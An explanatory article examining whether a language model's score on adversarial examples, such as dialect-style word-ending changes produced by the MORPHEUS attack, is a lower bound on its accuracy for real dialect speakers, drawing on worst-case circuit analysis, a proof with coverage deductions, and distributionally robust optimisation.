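# Adversarial examples as lower bounds on generalisation

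## The claim and the terms it uses

In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. Attackers can use adversarial examples to get past a misinformation filter, and developers can use them to find its weaknesses before attackers do. Since 2021, some researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, have suggested that a model's score on adversarial examples could also be a lower bound on its score on real data for which nobody has a test set, meaning that the model should do at least that well on the real data.

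Dialects are one reason to want such a bound. Developers usually test a system on labelled examples in the standard form of a language, but people who write differently also use it. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant running the model gpt-5.6-terra on 400 questions about the contents of email archives. It answered 92.8% correctly, but accuracy fell by 3.9 points when they used rules to rewrite the questions with documented features of Indian English. On a benchmark where the assistant has to carry out tasks with software tools, its success rate fell by 14.7 points from 52.7%. Chen and colleagues call their rewritten requests "synthetic stress tests rather than samples of how individual speakers write", so these results don't show how well the assistant would work for a real user in Mumbai.

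Labelled text by real speakers would settle the matter, but many varieties have very little of it. The benchmark of English dialect text in *DiaLLM* (2026) covers only sentiment and sarcasm. New Zealand English has no benchmark, so *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) uses word lists instead, one of them from Wiktionary. Dialect resources in India are "comparatively sparse", according to *INDIC DIALECT* (2026), and most resources for Basque are for Standard Basque, according to *A Catalog of Basque Dialectal Resources* (2026).

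### Terms

If a company wants to offer a question-answering system in Singapore, its *source test set* is the labelled data it already has, such as a thousand questions in standard English with their correct answers. The *target distribution*, which the company wants to know about but has no labels for, is the questions Singaporeans will type, in the proportions they will type them. *Generalisation* is a model's ability to handle inputs it did not learn from, which here means its accuracy on the target distribution. A model that gets 90% of the standard questions right and 70% of the Singaporean ones has only partly generalised. The difference between the two kinds of question is a *natural distribution shift*, because it comes from two groups of people writing differently and not from anyone altering the questions.

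Without labels for the target, the company can try to simulate it by using rules or dictionaries to alter each test example in ways that should keep the correct answer the same. The example's *variant set* is the original together with all the altered versions the simulation allows. For instance, the variant set of "Where does she live?" might include "Where do she live?" and "Where she live?". An *adversarial attack* is a procedure that searches the variant set for the version on which a given model does worst. If the model fails on "Where she live?", that version is an adversarial example for this model, though perhaps not for another.

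Suppose the model does fail there and answers the other two versions correctly. In an average-case test it scores two thirds of a point for the question, because it answers a randomly drawn variant correctly two times in three. The average of these scores over the whole test set is the *random-variant accuracy*. In a worst-case test it scores zero, because one failing variant is enough. The *worst-case accuracy* is the share of questions for which the model answers every variant correctly, which is the accuracy it would have if the most harmful variant replaced each original question. Real attacks seldom try every variant, and one that tried only "Where do she live?" would count this question as correct. The *attacked accuracy*, which is the score on the variants an attack actually found, can therefore never be below the worst-case accuracy and can be well above it.

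*Coverage* is the share of real target inputs that fall inside the variant sets. It measures the simulation, not the model. If half of the inputs Singaporeans type contain local words that the company's rules never produce, coverage is at most one half, however thoroughly the attack searches.

### The claim in two strengths

The claim comes from work on code-mixing, in which multilingual speakers use several languages in one sentence. One real example begins "The man que vino ayer" (the man who came yesterday). In *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street*, Tan and Joty (2021) built two attacks that replace words or phrases in an English test sentence with translations. They wrote that a model's performance on suitable adversarial examples "could act as a lower bound" on how well it generalises to the distribution those examples simulate. So if a model scores 40% under attack, it should score at least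 40% on that distribution.

The target in that sentence is the simulated distribution, but in their ethics statement Tan and Joty write that the attacks could give a lower bound for "naturally occurring code-mixed text". A bound on simulated text follows almost directly from arithmetic, since no average over a set can be lower than the set's minimum. A bound on real text also requires the simulated text to cover what people write, and Tan and Joty acknowledge that their methods "do not fully model real code-mixing". In their conclusion, they write more cautiously of approximating a lower bound. A company with users cares about the bound on real text, so *bound claim* will mean that version: the score under attack is a lower bound on the score on the target distribution.

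Later that year, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021) made the claim more firmly, without the "could", in *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems*, which sets out a six-step testing framework. They objected that many attacks change several things about a sentence at once and so produce unnatural text. They argued that if an attack keeps to one *dimension*, meaning one axis along which language varies in the real world, the score on the resulting adversaries is "a valid lower bound performance for that dimension". Their procedure draws candidate variants of each test example from a distribution that models the dimension. The average-case test takes the mean score over the candidates, and the worst-case test takes the lowest.

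The restriction makes the claim easier to defend but narrower. A Singaporean's question may differ from the test set in grammar, spelling and vocabulary at once, and separate bounds for each do not give a bound for all three combined. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) compares models on simulated second-language English, on typing errors, and on both together. The results for either one alone did not always indicate how models performed on the combination.

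(The phrase "lower bound" also turns up in research on how much training data a robust model needs and on the smallest perturbation that can harm a model, and those are different subjects.)

Tan and colleagues' first reason for not simply collecting the data is cost. They cite a price of 60,000 dollars for one set of 96,000 question–answer pairs, and a tester would need a new set for every dimension and every combination of dimensions. The problem is worse for code-mixing, where the combinations are of languages.

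Their other answer is that people cannot guess what will break a particular model. Tan and colleagues direct this at CheckList, a behavioural testing method whose paper won the best-paper award at a leading NLP conference in 2020. People write most of its test examples by hand, so it may make a system look more reliable than it is. Later evidence supports their factual claim. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested seven models, all now old, on ten paraphrases of each query in a small benchmark. The same phrasing was worst for all the Llama models on only 2% of the queries, for both Gemma models on 13%, and for all seven models on almost none, so no fixed list of hard sentences could have been the worst case for all of them.

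This second answer is a good reason to search for bad cases by machine, but a weaker reason to believe the bound claim. Missing the worst case is a fault only in a test meant to find it. An ordinary labelled sample of Singaporean questions would also miss the worst case, but it would directly estimate accuracy on the target. Tan and colleagues themselves call test sets from other domains and writing styles the gold standard. The main argument for using attacks is the lack of such a sample.

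### Worst cases in circuits and software

Tan and Joty describe their idea as "akin to worst-case analysis", a technique from electronics. The European space-standards body ECSS (2011) defines it as "performance prediction of the circuit in the worst case condition". An engineer calculates how far each part can drift from its nominal value, then checks whether the circuit still works with the parts at their limits.

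The System Reliability Center's *Worst Case Circuit Analysis (WCCA)* works through a capacitor with a nominal value of 1,200 microfarads. Cold can take away 28% of its capacitance and hard vacuum 20%. Both shifts have a known direction, so they add up to 48%. Manufacturing tolerance (20%) and ageing (10%) can go either way, and the analyst combines them as the square root of the sum of their squares:

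$$\sqrt{20^2 + 10^2} \approx 22.4$$

At worst, the capacitor has lost 70.4% of its capacitance, leaving about 355 microfarads. If the circuit works with that capacitor and with every other part at its own limit, it will work with any values in between.

The strictest version of the method, extreme value analysis, requires only the limits of each part's value and no probabilities. *Design and Analysis of Electronic Circuits for Worst Case Environments*, a guide from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, compares it with Monte Carlo analysis, which simulates many random combinations of part values. Monte Carlo gives a more realistic estimate, but the engineer must know the probability of each value.

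This is perhaps the best argument for worst-case tests of language models too. Linguists have recorded the grammatical features of many varieties of English. Those records are enough for a tester who wants the minimum score, but an average score also requires knowing how often speakers use each feature.

Engineers acknowledge the drawbacks of extreme value analysis. JPL lists it as the most pessimistic of its methods, and it gives only a pass or fail result. According to the System Reliability Center, a circuit that passes "will always function properly", but a failure gives too little information to assess the risk. A language model's score under attack is likewise more informative when it is high. If the bound claim holds, a high score would mean that the model also scores high on real text, whereas a score of 8% is compatible with either 10% or 80% on real text.

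Tan and Joty cite an odd paper for the analogy. In a three-page article, *DC Statistical Circuit Analysis for Bipolar IC's Using Parameter Correlations*, Divekar (1984) measured a sample of a simple circuit and compared the results with worst-case and statistical simulations, with and without the correlations between device parameters. Divekar concluded that a simulation has to include the correlations. Worst-case analysis is only one of the methods compared, and the article is hardly a defence of it.

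Nassif, Strojwas and Director (1986), in *A Methodology for Worst-Case Analysis of Integrated Circuits*, explain that engineers often run worst-case analysis on correlated parameters and get designs that are "unnecessarily pessimistic". If two parameters always rise and fall together, no chip has one at its maximum and the other at its minimum, so designing for that chip wastes effort. Features of language are correlated too. One of Tan and Joty's adversarial examples mixes English, Russian, Swahili and Chinese in one pair of sentences, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing it. Adding such examples to a variant set cannot raise the minimum, so the lower bound remains true but can become too low to be useful.

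The analogy is also loose because the two methods find the worst case differently. A circuit analyst knows which direction of change in each part hurts performance, and can go straight to the worst combination. Nobody knows this for a language model, so an attack has to search for the worst case and may miss it. A circuit that passes also works every time, whereas a worst-case accuracy of 60% is an average over test examples and guarantees nothing about a user's next question.

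Tan and colleagues draw a second parallel, with boundary value testing of software, in which a tester tries the extremes of the range a program should handle. *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus* (Hamburg and Roman, 2025) gives the example of a login name that must have 6 to 15 characters. The tester tries lengths 5, 6, 15 and 16, along with the empty string, because programmers tend to set limits slightly wrong. The technique works only where the inputs have an order, so that everything between two valid lengths is also valid. Sentences have no such order, so no sentence lies at the edge of its dialect the way 15 lies at the edge of the permitted lengths.

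Even with numbers, passing a test at the boundary doesn't guarantee correct behaviour in the interior. Hamburg and Roman describe a program that should accept every value up to 10 but accepts only 10. It passes the tests at 10 and 11 and fails at 9. Boundary value testing is good at finding a common kind of bug, but it doesn't give a lower bound on anything. The circuit is a much closer analogy.

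### Bounds and rankings

Tan and Joty follow the claim with a supporting example. Earlier work by Tan and others had shown that a system robust to adversarial changes of word endings was "less perplexed" by dialect text, meaning that it predicted such text better. Tan and Joty say one can likewise reasonably expect a system that is robust to code-mixed adversaries "to also perform better on real code-mixed text". This presumably compares the system with a less robust one, whereas their claim is about two scores of the same system.

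The *ranking claim* is that a model which does better under attack will also do better on the target distribution. It is weaker than the bound claim in that it gives no number, but neither claim implies the other. Suppose model A scores 40% under attack and model B scores 30%. If A then gets 60% on real text and B gets 75%, both bounds hold but the ranking is wrong. If instead A gets 35% and B gets 25%, the ranking is right but both bounds are false. Even plenty of evidence that robust models do better on dialect text is therefore not evidence for the bound. A ranking is enough for choosing between two models, but deciding whether a model is good enough to release at all requires the number.

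Real results also show that a lower bound can hold without preserving the ranking of models by average score. Cao and colleagues measure a lower bound for language models as the score on the worst of the eleven phrasings of each query, where the score is an estimated rate of winning against GPT-4 Turbo. Within those eleven phrasings the bound necessarily holds for every model, but six of the 21 pairs among the seven models change order between the average score and the worst one. For example, Llama-2-13b-chat beats the smaller Llama-2-7b-chat on average, 23.97 to 19.52, but loses to it on the worst phrasings, 4.83 to 5.42. Most of the gaps in the worst scores of those six pairs are under one point, so some of the reversals may be noise.

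*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. It tested models on several paraphrases of each question, without searching for the ones that would lower scores most, and most models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original wording. The original score was therefore not a lower bound for those models, although the ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

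Some recent work with simulated variation makes neither claim about real speakers. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* limits its conclusions to the synthetic conditions it specifies and draws none about text by second-language writers. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to the behaviour of the systems they tested.

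## When a worst-case score is a lower bound

The claim that a worst-case score is a lower bound rests on an inequality that can be proved in a few lines. People can reasonably dispute whether real text meets the inequality's conditions.

### The inequality

Suppose the questions in the source test set are a random sample from a distribution $P$, so that each draw from $P$ gives a question $x$ and its correct answer $y$. Let $V(x)$ be the variant set of $x$, and let $s(x', y)$ be the model's score on the version $x'$ when the correct answer is $y$. Usually the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but the proof works for any score between 0 and 1. Worst-case accuracy is the lowest score in each variant set, averaged over questions:

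$$W = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\min_{x' \in V(x)} s(x', y)\Big]$$

Now take a population of users who have the same questions in mind, in the same proportions, but word them in their own way. Someone who wants to ask $x$ types some member of $V(x)$, and the correct answer is still $y$. Let $K(x' \mid x)$ be the share of occasions on which these users word $x$ as $x'$. The model's real accuracy for them is

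$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sum_{x' \in V(x)} K(x' \mid x)\, s(x', y)\Big]$$

For each question, the sum is a weighted average of scores, so it is at least as large as the smallest score. Averaging over the questions gives $R \ge W$.

$W$ does not depend on the frequencies $K$, so it is a lower bound on $R$ for every population of this kind. If the members of one population always happen to type the worst version, $R$ equals $W$ for that population, so no number higher than $W$ is a lower bound for all of them.

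The proof is about $P$, not the thousand questions in the test set. Almost nothing a Singaporean types will be a version of one of those thousand, so coverage has to mean that applying the simulation's rules to every question $P$ could yield would produce what people type.

### Four questions with three versions each

A small example shows what the inequality does and doesn't promise. A model faces four questions, each with a variant set of three versions:

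| Question | Original | Version 2 | Version 3 | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | 2/3 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | right | wrong | 1/3 | 0 |

Accuracy on the original wording is 3/4, random-variant accuracy is 2/3 and worst-case accuracy is 1/4.

There are 81 ways to choose one version of each question. The model scores at least 1/4 on all of them, because it gets question 1 right however the user words it. It scores exactly 1/4 on six and full marks on twelve. Its score on a population that mixes versions is a weighted average of these scores, so that can't fall below 1/4 either.

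Suppose an attack finds the failures on questions 2 and 4 but misses the one on question 3. The reported attacked accuracy is then 2/4. But users who type version 2 of question 2 and version 3 of questions 3 and 4 see an accuracy of 1/4, so the reported score is not a lower bound for them.

The variant sets can also be incomplete. If people use a fourth wording of question 1 that the model gets wrong, the model's accuracy is 0 on a population that uses that wording and the failing versions of the other questions. A perfect search of the listed versions would still give a worst-case score of 1/4.

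### What each broken premise costs

The proof assumes that the attack finds the worst version of every question, that the variant sets contain every wording people use, that users ask the same questions as the test set in the same proportions, and that rewording never changes the correct answer. Using the result also requires a test set large enough that its average is close to the average over $P$. Real tests will fail to meet all of these conditions to some degree.

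This does not necessarily make the bound useless, because each failure can lower it by only a limited amount. The formula below is a direct extension of the proof above and is not taken from the literature.

The attacked accuracy $A$ exceeds the worst-case accuracy $W$ by the *search gap* $g$, so $W = A - g$. In the toy example, $g$ is 1/4.

Suppose users' questions come from a different distribution $P'$. The *total variation distance* $t$ between $P$ and $P'$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of questions. If 20% of the test questions but 25% of the users' questions are about travel, and nothing else about the mix differs, $t$ is 0.05. Moving from $P$ to $P'$ can change the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most $t$, so worst-case accuracy on the users' questions is at least $W - t$. *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms*, a set of lecture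 slides by Mohri, gives a two-line proof of a slightly looser bound, $W - 2t$. It sums the absolute differences in probability, which counts each shift twice because whatever probability some questions gain, others lose.

Let $u$, the uncovered share, be the share of real inputs that lie outside the variant set of the question the user had in mind. The model may fail on all of them. Let $l$ be the share of real inputs that are inside the variant set but whose correct answer has changed, perhaps because a word means something else in the dialect. The simulation counts the old answer to such an input as correct, even though it is now wrong.

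If a user words $x$ as $x'$, and the correct answer to $x'$ is $y'$, then

$$s(x', y') \ge \min_{v \in V(x)} s(v, y) - \mathbf{1}[x' \text{ uncovered}] - \mathbf{1}[x' \text{ covered},\ y' \ne y]$$

where each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. When either condition holds, the right-hand side is at most zero and the inequality is trivial. When neither does, it is the original argument. Averaging over the users' questions gives

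$$R \ge A - g - u - t - l$$

For a model with an attacked accuracy of 0.70, a search gap of 0.05, 10% of inputs uncovered, a shift of 0.05 in the questions and 3% of answers changed, the bound is

$$0.70 - 0.05 - 0.10 - 0.05 - 0.03 = 0.47$$

So a reported 70% would guarantee only 47%. If half of real inputs were uncovered, the bound would be 7%.

The deductions are pessimistic, because they assume that every failure falls on a question that the model would otherwise have got right. If the uncovered inputs were spread evenly over the questions, the deduction for them would be 10% of the worst-case accuracy of 0.65, or 0.065 rather than 0.10. But they may well be spread unevenly, because the inputs that a simulation can't produce could easily be the ones furthest from standard English.

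The division between $u$ and $t$ is partly a matter of convention. A question about hawker centres, which don't appear in the source test set, could count as a new question or as an uncovered input. Either choice gives a valid bound, and counting the question as both only makes the bound lower than necessary.

Changed answers count towards $l$ only if they occur among the inputs people type, not among the variants an attack finds. When one of those variants has a new correct answer, the tester may mark a correct response as an error. That makes $A$ too low, which weakens the bound without making it false.

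Without an exhaustive search or a proof about the model, a tester can only guess at the search gap $g$. Suppose the model fails on one in a hundred versions of each question, and an attack tries 50 versions of each at random. The attack will miss the failures on about 60% of questions ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$), so the measured accuracy will be about 60% when worst-case accuracy is zero. Nothing in the result would show that the attack had missed these failures.

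Even an incomplete search would give a lower bound on the real accuracy, on average, if Tan and colleagues drew their candidates from a distribution that matched how often people use each version. The candidates' mean score would then equal the real accuracy on average, and the lowest score can't exceed the mean, however few candidates the tester drew. But a tester with such a distribution could just report the mean, which estimates the real accuracy directly. Without such a distribution, the guarantee requires a complete search.

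### What the variant sets buy

Bounds with this structure are much older than adversarial testing of language models. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) studied classifiers trained in one domain and used in another, such as a spam filter applied to a new user's email. Their first theorem says that the target error is at most the source error, plus a measure of how much the two distributions differ (twice the total variation distance), plus a term for how much the correct labels differ. Apart from the factor of two, the formula above roughly reduces to this bound if each variant set contains only the original question.

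For dialects such a bound is often useless. Under total variation, "Where she live?" is as different from "Where does she live?" as it is from a question about tax. If every user rewords every question, the two distributions have no sentences in common and the distance is at its maximum.

Variant sets avoid this problem by treating some different sentences as versions of the same question, but the bound then starts from a lower score. Suppose the model above scores 0.90 on the original wording, and half of real users' questions are in standard English. Leaving aside $t$ and $l$, the bound is $0.90 - 0.50 = 0.40$ without variant sets and $0.70 - 0.05 - 0.10 = 0.55$ with them. If no users wrote in standard English, the bound with variant sets would still be 0.55, provided that coverage stayed at 90%, while the bound without them would be negative and therefore uninformative.

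Adding a variant that people use therefore raises the bound whenever coverage rises by more than worst-case accuracy falls.

Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, prove something close to the coverage deduction. In their setting, an adversary chooses a distribution of altered inputs for each example. The adversary may have infinitely many distributions to choose from, so the learner trains on a small set of representative ones. If every distribution the adversary could choose is within total variation distance $\varepsilon'$ of a representative one, the guarantee weakens by $\varepsilon'$. Likewise, if a dialect simulation is nearly right, the guarantee weakens by at most the distance between the simulated wordings and the real ones, though someone still has to show that this distance is small.

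### Sampling error and corpus-level scores

A test set is a sample, so its attacked accuracy may be higher than the average over $P$. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how often this happens. For $n$ independent scores between 0 and 1, the probability that their mean exceeds its expected value by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. It is a special case of a more general inequality that Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, use in their work on adversarial error. Setting the probability to 5% gives

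$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 examples the margin is about 3.9 points, which lowers the bound in the example from 0.47 to about 0.43. With 100 examples it is 12 points. With the four toy questions it is 61 points, so we can't conclude anything from them about the model beyond those four questions. The usual normal approximation would give a smaller margin, about 2.4 points for 1,000 examples and a score of 0.70. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it holds for any sample size and any distribution of scores.

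The scores have to be independent, which they are if the examples are a random sample and the attack treats each one separately. If the tester tuned the attack on the test set, or if many of the questions are about the same paragraph, the margin is too small.

The other deductions are estimates too. A tester could estimate $u$ by collecting unlabelled text from speakers and checking whether the rules could have produced each sentence, but a sample of 100 sentences again leaves a margin of 12 points. Estimating $l$ is harder because it requires the correct answers to real inputs. A tester who has those answers already has a labelled sample of the target, and can measure the model's accuracy on it with the same margin and without running an attack. The formula is worth using only when the deductions take less work to establish than the accuracy itself. This might happen if linguists checked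 a set of dialect rules once and developers then used it for many tasks.

The proof also requires the score to be an average over examples. BLEU, a common measure of machine translation, doesn't meet this requirement because it pools its counts over the whole test set before calculating a score. It counts the word sequences in a system's translations that match those in reference translations.

A simpler measure of the same type, the share of all output words that are correct, shows the problem. Suppose the system outputs two words for one version of sentence A, one of them correct (50%), and ten words for another version, six of them correct (60%). Sentence B has only one version, for which nine of the ten output words are correct. An attack that minimises each sentence's own score picks the first version of A, and the total is 10 out of 12, or 83%. Users who type the second version get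 15 out of 20, or 75%. The score under attack is higher than the score on real text, even though the search was complete and the variant sets included every version. Averaging sentence-level scores avoids the problem, but the bound then applies to that average and not to BLEU.

### Bounds over a set of distributions

The inequality holds for a whole set of populations at once, and there is a general theory of such guarantees. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) began in inventory management, where a firm has to decide how much to stock without knowing the distribution of demand. In machine learning, one chooses a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions around the data and considers the worst average loss over the set:

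$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell]$$

If the loss $\ell$ is one minus the score, an upper bound on the loss gives a lower bound on the score. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) usually means training a model to make the worst-case loss small, but one can also calculate that loss for a model that is already trained.

Researchers often define the set as every distribution within some distance of the data. One such distance is the *Wasserstein distance*, which in its simplest form is the smallest average distance that examples have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

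Worst-case accuracy on perturbed examples is a special case of worst-case accuracy under distribution shift. Khim and Loh consider numerical inputs, such as images, that an adversary can shift by up to a distance $\varepsilon$. They prove that the average of the per-example worst losses equals the worst average loss over all distributions reachable without moving any example further than $\varepsilon$. Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, reached the same equality in 2017. They also showed that limiting only the *average* distance gives the adversary more power, since it can move some examples less in order to move others further where that does the most harm.

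In the toy example, suppose versions 2 and 3 of each question are one edit away from the original, and the unlisted failing version of question 1 is two edits away. If no question may change by more than one edit, the worst accuracy is 1/4, as before. If the limit is one edit per question on average, the adversary can reduce accuracy to zero by making two edits to question 1, one each to questions 2 and 3, and none to question 4, whose original already fails.

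Searching every distribution in such a set sounds hopeless, but it reduces to a separate search for each example. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use this to produce a certificate, meaning a limit on the loss that they can calculate from data. For a radius $\rho$ and any price $\gamma \ge 0$, it says that with high probability

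$$\sup_{Q:\, W_c(Q, P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sup_{z}\big\{\ell(z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_i)\big\} + \epsilon_n$$

Here $c(z, z_i)$ measures how large a change turns the example $z_i$ into $z$, $W_c$ is the Wasserstein distance based on $c$, and $\epsilon_n$ allows for sampling error. The adversary incurs a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of change, so it changes an example only if the extra loss outweighs the penalty. The term $\gamma\rho$ adds back the largest penalty it could have incurred.

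Suppose the budget for the toy questions is $\rho = 1/4$ of an edit per question, or one edit in all, and the penalty is $\gamma = 1$ per edit. Breaking question 2 or 3 adds one unit of loss but takes one edit, so the penalty cancels the gain. Question 1 takes two edits, so the penalty exceeds the gain. Only question 4, which is already wrong, contributes to the sum, and it adds 1/4 to the average. Adding $\gamma\rho = 1/4$ gives a loss of at most 1/2. This bound is exact for these four questions, since one edit can break one more question.

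For neural networks, the search inside the sum is the hard part. Sinha and colleagues can do it efficiently if the loss changes smoothly with the input and the penalty for changing the input is high, which restricts them to small distances. For networks made of ReLUs, a popular kind of unit whose output has a kink, they prove that finding the worst case is NP-hard, so an efficient method that always works is unlikely to exist. The search is even harder for sentences, because it can't move gradually from one word to another, such as from "does" to "do".

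The sampling term is also a problem because it grows with the complexity of the model class, and Sinha and colleagues warn that their bounds may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications. They left this term out when they compared the certificate with the worst loss on test data in experiments on artificial data and handwritten digits. Without it, the certificate was almost tight near the level of robustness the model had achieved in training.

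Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, avoid the search. They treat the model as a black box and compute their certificate from only the mean and variance of its loss on the source data. They applied it to large image classifiers and to two language datasets, one of them Yelp reviews. Scores that are not averages over single examples, such as AUC and BLEU, need extra work. AUC compares pairs of examples, so they rewrite it as an average over pairs and use a larger distance.

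This convenience comes from using a different distance, the Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same inputs. It runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when they have no inputs in common, so it has the same problem with dialects as total variation. If half of users' inputs never occur in the source data and the rest match it, the distance is about 0.54. For a model with a 10% error rate on the source data, Weber and colleagues' formula then allows an error rate of up to 80%. A Wasserstein set can include sentences that never occur in the source data, so it suits adversarial testing better.

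### Choosing the distance

A certificate for every distribution within radius $\rho$ covers Singaporean users only if their questions are within that radius. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) formalise the dilemma in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*. Their bound on a trained model's excess loss in the target environment contains a term for the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the set, which falls as the radius grows and reaches zero once the set contains the target. Another term, the price of robustness, rises with the radius.

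These correspond closely to the uncovered share and the lower score from larger variant sets. Choosing a radius poses the same coverage problem as choosing a list of rules, except that the tester picks a number. A tester who doesn't know whether a set of dialect rules produces the sentences people write also won't know how many edits away those sentences are.

Recent work on choosing the radius supports this. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that the extent of the shift is generally unknown, and that many methods rely on "heuristic or even arbitrary choices in practice". Its method orders the training examples within each group, holds out those at either end, and picks the radius that works best for minority groups in the held-out examples. This requires no target data, but it assumes that the real shift resembles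 the variation already in the training set. There is little reason to assume this for a dialect absent from the training data.

Other methods use outcomes from the setting they are meant for. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) bases the radius on a high quantile of forecast errors, which makes it large enough to have covered most of the outcomes. This is sensible for a forecaster, who soon learns what happened, but a developer with no labelled dialect text has no comparable record of errors.

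*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) selects the radius by how often the certificate holds on batches of data. It also warns that covering the average of a finite batch is different from covering the population mean, and that neither is the same as having a set that contains the whole distribution. This matters for the bound claim too. A score under attack can be below the real score even though the variant sets miss most of what people write, because the model happens to do well on the rest. Such a result is evidence about that model and population, but it doesn't show that the premises hold for others.

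Li and colleagues argue that some information about the shift is necessary, and distinguish between knowing its size and knowing its direction. If only the size is known, DRO does well, because the size can serve as the radius. With dialects, the direction is better known than the size, since linguists have documented many of the features but not how many of them a given user will put in one question. When the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated, Li and colleagues find that *robust satisficing* can do better than DRO. This method limits how fast the loss can grow with distance from the data, instead of fixing a radius. A developer could report that rate of growth without knowing how far users' questions are from the data, but would need the distance to turn the rate into a lower bound on accuracy for those users.

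## Word endings and English dialects

The dialect evidence Tan and Joty cite for their claim is about *inflections*, the forms a word takes to show things like tense and number. English makes most of them by adding an ending, such as the "-s" in "wants", but "went" is also an inflection of "go".

Many speakers use these forms differently from standard English. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from linguists' studies. Speakers of African American English may say "They seen it" or "The folks was there", and speakers of Colloquial Singapore English may say "He want to see how we talk". People who learned English as a second language also vary in the endings they use. *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) identifies typical features of learners' English from essays by speakers of ten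 first languages. One is a singular noun where standard English has a plural, which turns a line of a maths problem into "Joe has twice as many car as Robert".

Word endings are a good way to test the claim that adversarial examples are lower bounds on generalisation. Changing a word's ending usually doesn't change the meaning of the sentence, so the correct answer stays the same. Each word also has only a few forms, which a program can look up in a dictionary.

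### The MORPHEUS attack

Tan and colleagues' attack, MORPHEUS, searches for the combination of word forms that most reduces a model's performance. In one of their examples, the language model BERT answered the question "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" with "2018".

MORPHEUS uses a program to label each word's part of speech, and picks out the nouns, verbs and adjectives. It goes through these from left to right, listing each word's other forms with the same part of speech, so the noun "duck" can become "ducks" but not "ducking". It runs the model on the question with each form in place and measures the *loss*, which rises as the model gives the correct answer less probability. If any form raises the loss, MORPHEUS keeps the one that raises it most before moving on to the next word.

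| Word | Other forms | Form in the final question |
|---|---|---|
| is | be, am, are, was, were, been, being | are |
| suspended | suspend, suspends, suspending | suspended |
| team | teams | team |
| scheduled | schedule, schedules, scheduling | schedule |
| return | returns, returned, returning | returned |

The result is "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", and BERT now responds that the passage contains no answer. This scores zero, so the attack stops. If the model had still scored above zero at the end of the sentence, MORPHEUS would have tried again from the last word to the first.

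One pass through this question tests only 17 changes of form, while the full set of variants contains 8 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 questions, so the search can miss the one on which the model does worst.

MORPHEUS needs only the model's outputs. It can use the final score in place of the loss if the score responds to small changes. Question-answering scores often stay at their maximum for most variants and then drop sharply for one, so they give the search little guidance.

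Small choices in the code can change the variant sets. The open-source toolkit TextAttack has its own version of MORPHEUS for translation models, which skips very common words, so it couldn't have changed "is" to "are". A comment in TextAttack's code also describes a fault in which the part-of-speech labels don't match the ones the program is written to handle, so it finds no other forms for ordinary words, without reporting an error. A tester who ran the attack with this fault would see almost no drop in the score and might conclude that the model was robust.

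### Scores under attack

Tan and colleagues tested question answering and translation models, all of which are now old. For question answering they used SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passage doesn't answer. They scored the answers by F1, which measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one, averaged over questions. For translation they used 3,003 English sentences with French reference translations, and scored the output with BLEU. They compared MORPHEUS with a baseline that gives every noun, verb and adjective a random form.

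| Model and task | Original | Random forms | MORPHEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, answerable questions (F1) | 81.19 | 74.13 | 57.47 |
| SpanBERT, answerable questions (F1) | 88.52 | 84.88 | 69.47 |
| Transformer-big, English to French (BLEU) | 43.16 | 30.41 | 20.57 |

Random word forms lowered BERT's score by 7 points, and a search for harmful ones lowered it by 24. If the bound claim holds, BERT should score at least 57 when people ask the same questions with only the word endings changed. The BLEU scores don't give such a bound, because BLEU is not an average over sentences.

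Some of the translation failures were bizarre. When the attack changed "struck" to "strikes" and "Fox News" to "Foxes News" in a sentence about an air strike in Syria, Transformer-big produced a sentence about Nicolas Sarkozy visiting the Congo. For about 1.4% of the sentences, the attack made the model repeat the English instead of translating it.

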